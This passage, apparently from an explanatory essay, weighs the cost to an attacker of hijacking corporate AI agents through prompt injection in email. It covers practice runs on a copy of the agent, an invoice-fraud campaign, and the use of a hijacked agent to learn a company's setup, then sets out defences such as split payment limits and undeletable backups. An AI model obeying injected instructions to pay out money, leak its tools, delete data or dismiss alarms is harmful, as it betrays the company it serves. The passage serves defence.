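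The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success, and it leaves out failures on the attacker's own practice copy of the agent, which the company can't see. A company can make practice somewhat harder by keeping its agent's setup secret, including which tools it uses and how it sorts incoming email. Secrecy won't stop an attacker who has already hijacked one of the company's agents and used it to learn the setup.

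### Making the agent a smaller prize

Companies can act on the two conditions in Herley's argument by making valuable access less concentrated and harder to see. They can avoid announcing which employees' agents may make payments. An agent can refuse to list its tools for strangers. A hijacked agent might list them anyway, so ordinary software should also block such a list from leaving the company.

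Dividing access among several agents is more reliable, because it works even if the attacker knows everything about them. Suppose a company replaces one agent that can pay out $2 million with ten that can each pay out $200,000. The earlier attacker would spend $60,000 on each attack and expect to keep only about $24,000, so he would lose money. But if an attack costs him $418, he still profits, and the company would have to reduce each agent's limit below about $3,500 to make the attack unprofitable. An agent with that limit couldn't pay most large suppliers without a person's approval.

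To protect secrets, the company can give an agent only the files it needs for the current task and remove its access afterward. A spy who hijacks the agent then gets one project's documents instead of ten years of email. Separating private data from outside contact works against spies as well as thieves. Neither measure depends on the attacker's budget, although a spy can still attack the software that enforces the limits.

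Sabotage requires different controls. A company can keep backups that the agent can't delete, and delay large deletions until a person has approved them through a channel the agent can't use. It can also let an AI security analyst raise alarms but not dismiss them on its own. These limits slow the company's work, and the AI analyst saves less time if people have to review everything it marks as harmless.

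Trent recommends removing invisible characters from email before an agent reads it and sending the agent harmless test injections to see whether it obeys them. Both are cheap and would help against the invoice campaign. They would help less against a well-funded attacker who writes an ordinary-looking email for one agent, because that email may contain no invisible characters and may not resemble the tests.
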